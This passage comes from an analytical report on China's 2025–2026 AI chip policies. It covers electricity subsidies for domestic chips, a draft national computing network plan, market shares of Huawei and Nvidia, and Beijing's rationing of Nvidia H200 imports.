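| H20 | 1.00 | 350,000 | not eligible | none |
| Domestic, 30% more electricity | 1.30 | 455,000 | 227,500 | 23% |
| Domestic, 30% less work per kWh | 1.43 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 30% |
| Domestic, 50% more electricity | 1.50 | 525,000 | 262,500 | 33% |
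| Domestic, 50% less work per kWh | 2.00 | 700,000 | 350,000 | 50% |

A 50% discount therefore covers the cost of the extra electricity even in the worst case, and in the other cases the operator pays less for power than it would with H20s. The discount does not cover the cost of porting software or buying more chips to do the same work. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kWh, so halving its bill costs the province about 153 million yuan, or $22 million.

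Location can save an operator more than the discount does. Electricity costs as little as five cents per kWh in Gansu and Ningxia, compared with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai, according to Fortune (2026). A center in Gansu using chips that need twice as much electricity as H20s could pay 10 cents for work that would cost 25 cents on H20s in Shanghai. But a company can also run H20s in the west, and the discount removes one reason to prefer them there, their lower electricity costs.

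The H20 failed an efficiency standard even though the Financial Times' figures suggest domestic chips are less efficient, probably because the two comparisons measure different things. If the NDRC scored chips on arithmetic per watt, the H20's reduced computing speed would count against it. The Financial Times' figures probably describe practical work such as producing tokens, where the H20's fast memory helps, or else other domestic chips than the 910C. One 910C equals more than five H20s on peak arithmetic, so it would have to draw at least seven times an H20's power to be as inefficient on that measure as the figures suggest, which is implausible.

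### The draft plan for a national network

The largest sum is in a plan that Bloomberg reported on June 9, 2026, in *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. People familiar with the matter said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of linked data centers. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them, and local suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80% of the technology, such as AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. The total excludes private companies' own spending, such as that of Alibaba and Tencent.

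An 80% domestic share is looser than the November guidance, which allows no foreign AI chips in new state-funded projects. The drafters may have wanted to leave room for some Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's wording would also fit a share of all the equipment in a data center, in which case the AI chips could all be domestic and the foreign 20% could be other parts.

The sources said the plan was in early discussions and could change. The network itself is official policy. In April 2026 China's leadership included it in the "six networks" infrastructure program, which also covers water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Officials' later statements do not include the 2 trillion yuan or the 80% share.

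Nine days after Bloomberg's story, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao told reporters that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, according to 中国网's *中国发布丨国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) likewise predicts that computing projects will depend mainly on corporate investment. These accounts differ in emphasis from a plan financed mostly by government debt, but both could be true if private companies build their own centers alongside the state's.

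In August the NDRC said it was preparing a separate plan for each of the six networks (祝, 2026, *“六张网”建设加快推进，多地明确编制出台实施方案*). The government issued the telecommunications plan on November 26 (Ma, 2026, *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*). A national informatization plan in October again called for the computing network, but 第一财经's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026) mentions no quota for chips. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Beijing has adopted the draft Bloomberg described.

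The closest official text on chips is MIIT's five-year plan for the communications industry, issued on September 7. It calls for greater efforts to make computing facilities work with domestic chips, and for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to 央视新闻's *十万卡集群将越来越多！事关国产算力，重磅部署* (2026). China had 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, according to China Daily. If both figures refer to 16-bit arithmetic, reaching the target would take about 9.5 million more chips as fast as the 910C. Huawei shipped roughly 812,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025. James (2026) doubts that local chipmakers can produce enough for the draft plan's goal of a connected data center network by 2028, in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*.

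### Huawei and the smaller chipmakers

Most of these rules favor domestic suppliers in general. The November guidance, the Shanghai quota and the electricity discounts depend on whether a chip is Chinese, so a data center full of MetaX chips qualifies as well as one full of Huawei's Ascends. Only the two procurement lists name specific companies, and Huawei is the only one on both. Huawei also has the most chips to sell, so it stands to gain the most even from rules that treat all domestic suppliers alike.

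Cambricon, MetaX and Moore Threads benefit mainly because state-funded projects can no longer choose Nvidia. Reuters notes that developers' attachment to Nvidia's software had held back the three companies' sales, but engineers on these projects now have to switch. Once they have ported their programs to a MetaX chip, for example, MetaX can win the next order more easily.

Cambricon was on the December list with Huawei, which gave it an early chance to sell to ministries and state-owned companies, but it is missing from the May certification. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, calls this a notable omission. Cambricon did not necessarily fail, because an anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies can choose whether to submit their chips. MetaX and Moore Threads were not on the December list but passed the certification in May.

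The three companies took the top three places in the Hurun Report's ranking of Chinese AI companies in January 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026). Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, partly credited tighter US export restrictions, which had pushed Chinese buyers toward domestic chips before Beijing's rules did. The smaller companies must compete with Huawei for limited production at SMIC, so they may not be able to fill their orders even if a rule guarantees them customers.

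## What Chinese firms bought, and why some Nvidia H200 chips were let in

Nvidia's AI chip sales in China fell to almost nothing in the second half of 2025. They recovered for one quarter in 2026, after Beijing let in a limited number of H200s, but Nvidia stopped shipping those in November. Domestic chipmakers now have most of the market, but Chinese companies have kept trying to buy far more Nvidia chips than Beijing, Washington or Nvidia would allow.

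### Nvidia's sales

| Quarter ended | US position | Chinese position | Nvidia's sales in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | H20 allowed | Quiet guidance | $3.7 billion (all products) |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a license from April 9 | Quiet guidance | $4.6 billion (H20) |
| July 2025 | H20 licenses begin only in July | Quiet guidance, then first notices | None (H20) |
| October 2025 | H20 licensed | Notices, questioning, port checks | About $50 million (H20) |
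| October 2026 | H200 licensed | Limited approvals | $2.4 billion (Hopper chips) |

Nvidia sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). This was because the US license requirement blocked sales for most of the quarter. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August that the company could sell up to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical issues receded, Fortune also reported. Nvidia sold about 1% of that amount. Large orders never came, which the company blamed on geopolitical issues and stronger Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call.

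The $50 million in sales is the best public evidence that the notices worked, since the sales were legal under US rules and companies had bought $4.6 billion worth of the same chip two quarters earlier. US policy may also have caused some of the shortfall, because in August only a few Chinese customers had licenses and the US government had not yet published a rule for collecting its 15% share.

### Market shares

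Two research firms have estimated how the market divided. Estimates from Bernstein, a brokerage, cover AI chips and are reported in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. TrendForce's estimates cover AI servers and are reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026).

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
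|---|---|---|
| Bernstein: Nvidia | About 40% | About 8% |
| Bernstein: Huawei | About 40% | About 50% |
| TrendForce: Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers | 34% | 21% |
| TrendForce: Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers | 46% | 56% |
| TrendForce: chips designed by Chinese internet companies | 20% | 23% |

Bernstein and TrendForce agree on the direction of change but cannot be measuring the same thing. For 2025, Bernstein gives Nvidia alone a larger share than TrendForce gives all foreign suppliers together. One may be measuring sales value and the other units, which would produce different shares because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips sell at different prices. Cambricon's share is hard to determine because TrendForce groups it with Huawei. Bernstein's forecast leaves about 42% for all suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei, including Cambricon.

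Both forecasts date from June 2026, before Beijing approved any sizable H200 purchases. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the market in the years before the US controls. He did not say how he defined the market, and a high figure helped his case against the controls.

### Demand that the shares leave out

A company's share of sales in China is a poor measure of how many of its chips Chinese companies would buy if they could. By October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The card is a workstation product that complies with US export rules, and the companies plan to use it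 mainly for inference.

A year of scarcity had made the chip attractive despite its mediocre performance, which is close to that of the RTX Pro 6000D. Many Chinese companies had thought that older card overpriced in 2025, and the CAC then told some of them to drop it. Nvidia has since discontinued the card, and its price in China has doubled, according to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026).

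The orders overstate real demand, though. Chinese companies had asked for more than 6 million cards, twice what Nvidia could make for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia had told some customers to expect 5% to 10% of what they requested, so those customers had good reason to order at least ten times what they needed. Commercial shipments were due to start only in early 2027.

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and Chinese market shares do not include this use. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US bans from export to China. It does not describe the signs, so it is hard to believe that every leading model shows them. But Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, thinks such training may have taken place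 in foreign data centers.

### What slowed the switch to domestic chips

Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply in June 2026. Huawei made roughly 812,000 AI chips in 2025, too few to replace Nvidia quickly, and it could not easily order more.

Part of the difficulty is manufacturing. The Dutch company ASML, under US pressure, stopped selling China its advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC has to use older machines and expose some layers several times to print the finest patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of a defect, so the factory makes fewer working chips.

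Memory is a separate limit on Huawei's output. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron have dominated production, and the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. An Ascend processor is of little use without HBM, so a shortage can hold down Huawei's output even when SMIC has capacity to spare.

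Software matters most in training. To run a finished model on Ascend chips, engineers need to port a fixed set of routines, and each group of chips can answer requests independently. Researchers training a new model keep changing it, so they keep needing new routines. They also need thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others.

By June 2026, Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on them (Shen 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*). Pre-training is the first and most demanding stage, in which a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of data. Chinese labs had begun to move some training onto domestic chips, and Shen surveys five models that used them at different stages.

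The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, had persistent technical problems, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference. In 2026 it reportedly ordered 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, equal to about a fifth of all the AI chips Huawei shipped in 2025. Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and decode, the stage of inference that generates output, so the order alone doesn't show that DeepSeek has solved its training problems. DeepSeek was also among the companies hoping to get H200s in the summer of 2026.

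Analysts told the Associated Press that the Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. Reuters considers the H200 still ahead of the Chinese alternatives, especially for training with Nvidia's software (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026).

### US permission and Beijing's refusal

President Donald Trump cleared the H200 for sale to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. On January 13, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, said it would review applications one by one. Exporters had to give assurances about US supply and security, submit chips to third-party testing and prevent remote access by prohibited parties, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). The US government also wanted a share of the money, so Nvidia had to bring the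 chips into the United States from Taiwan, where its supplier TSMC makes them, and pay a 25% tariff before sending them on to China.

The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing then kept them from buying. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) describes a deliberate restriction that lasted for months, though the authorities do not appear to have published an order.

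US testimony supports this account. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee on July 14 that "very few shipments against licenses" had taken place and called the quantity trivial, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Kessler had a reason to play down the sales to lawmakers who disliked them, but he was speaking on the record, and his department issues the licenses.

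### The partial opening

Six days before Kessler testified, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could be allowed to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips. That was less than half of what companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). A source separately told the South China Morning Post that the government planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy the chip.

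Each buyer would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet its needs, as officials had also asked H20 buyers to do in August 2025. This time, a company that wanted to train a large model could give a convincing reason. Analysts whom Feng quotes saw the plan as a way to ease a temporary shortage of training capacity while domestic chipmakers caught up. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export control lawyer, said Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the country's computing gap in the near term.

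By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, two people told the Financial Times, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The US had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 each. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, and regulators told them they could ship it to Hong Kong and use it there. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners began taking orders again, but the NDRC had to approve every purchase, according to Now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*.

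Hong Kong lacks data centers, and companies worried about its power supply, so it was a poor place for so many chips. An H200 can draw about 700 watts, so the roughly 600,000 that Reuters' sources said were in storage there by early November would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. By then, Beijing had still not approved large imports into the mainland, although several major internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each.

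Smaller quantities arrived through intermediaries. One person told Reuters that sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US trade restrictions, named a supplier in October for two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (over $60,000) each.

### Whether the deliveries account for the revenue

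Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on November 17 that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. *$5.4 Billion In Nvidia Chips Sit Idle In Hong Kong* (Prior, 2026) gives a price of $27,000 per chip, which can be used to check the reported deliveries against that sum. Prior gives no source for the price, and the total in his title is wrong, because 2 million chips, his figure for Chinese demand, would cost $54 billion.

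| Chips sold | Number | Value at $27,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Tencent only | 20,000 | $0.54 billion |
| Five companies with 10,000 each | 50,000 | $1.35 billion |
| Number that would match Nvidia's revenue | 89,000 | $2.4 billion |
| Ten companies with 10,000 each | 100,000 | $2.7 billion |
| Upper limit of the July plan | 200,000 | $5.4 billion |
| Chips stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | $16.2 billion |

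The two deliveries known in August account for less than a quarter of the revenue. Nine companies with 10,000 chips each would account for all of it, but Reuters wrote of "several" companies, which suggests fewer. If Nvidia added the 25% tariff to its price, about 71,000 chips would be enough to produce the revenue. Nvidia may also have sold chips for use in Hong Kong, which it has counted as part of China in earlier results, or complete systems, which cost more than the chips alone.

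Nvidia cannot have booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales in that quarter, because 600,000 chips would have brought in several times as much. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mostly reserved for Chinese customers. Many of the chips in Hong Kong may be the same ones and still lack a buyer with Beijing's permission.

### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

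On the same call, Kress said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data center chips out of its forecast for the next quarter. That alone would have been weak evidence that sales were ending, because Nvidia had also left them out in August and then sold $2.4 billion worth.

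New US rules came out the same week. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they require a license to supply advanced chips to data centers anywhere that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also require a license for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS's announcement (2026) concerns remote access through third countries and does not mention H200 sales, so the rules probably did not force Nvidia to stop.

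Politics is a more likely reason. According to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026), Huang had resigned the week before while facing allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and Nvidia's business in China came under closer scrutiny. Nvidia also had little to lose, because the H200 sales made up about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data center revenue it reported for the quarter, and Beijing was already refusing most deliveries.

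The rental rules may hurt Chinese companies more than the end of H200 shipments. Many could do without the H200, which Beijing rationed anyway, as long as they could rent better chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

### What displaced Nvidia

Huang blamed Washington, saying Nvidia had competed well in China until export controls shut it out. Others put more weight on Beijing's own plans. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, infers from the idle chips in Hong Kong that China is confident it can replace US chips "over the medium term".

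The order of events separates the effects of US restrictions and Chinese pressure fairly well. Between April and July 2025, sales stopped because the United States blocked the H20, while China did little more than advise against buying it. From August 2025, the US licensed first the H20 and then the H200, but Chinese officials discouraged or refused purchases, and sales stayed close to zero for about a year. Huang's explanation does not account for that year. When both governments allowed some sales in the late summer of 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth within a quarter, so Chinese buyers had not lost interest.

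It is harder to tell whether Beijing would have turned against Nvidia without any US restrictions. Beijing was also pressing carmakers to buy local chips in 2024, which suggests a wider policy of replacing foreign suppliers. But one aim of that year's guidance on AI chips was to prepare companies for further US restrictions, and the existing controls had already given Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The guidance was also mild, and Nvidia's sales in China were growing that year. Officials took a harder line only after the United States cut off the H20, which showed how exposed Chinese companies were. Beijing would probably have pushed domestic chips anyway, but the US controls sped this up and gave companies their own reason to go along.

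### Whether the refusals were bargaining

Beijing may also have held back approvals to win concessions from Washington, such as access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which remained banned. The H200 permission came after trade negotiations, and SAMR had announced its antitrust finding during earlier talks. Keeping hundreds of thousands of chips just across the border in Hong Kong would let Beijing reward a US concession quickly.

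Refusing the H200 was a weak threat, however. It cost Nvidia sales and the US government tariff revenue, but it also kept computing power away from Chinese labs, as American critics of the deal wanted. Chinese officials also didn't say publicly what they wanted in return for letting the chips in. Trump visited Beijing for a summit in May 2026, while Huang was also there, but two months later Kessler called shipments trivial.

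Industrial policy better explains the terms of the approvals. If Beijing had wanted only a concession, it would not have needed to limit the chips to training, ask each company why a Chinese chip would not do, or keep most of the hardware off the mainland. Those conditions allowed Nvidia chips for training, where domestic chips were weakest, and reserved the much larger inference market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.
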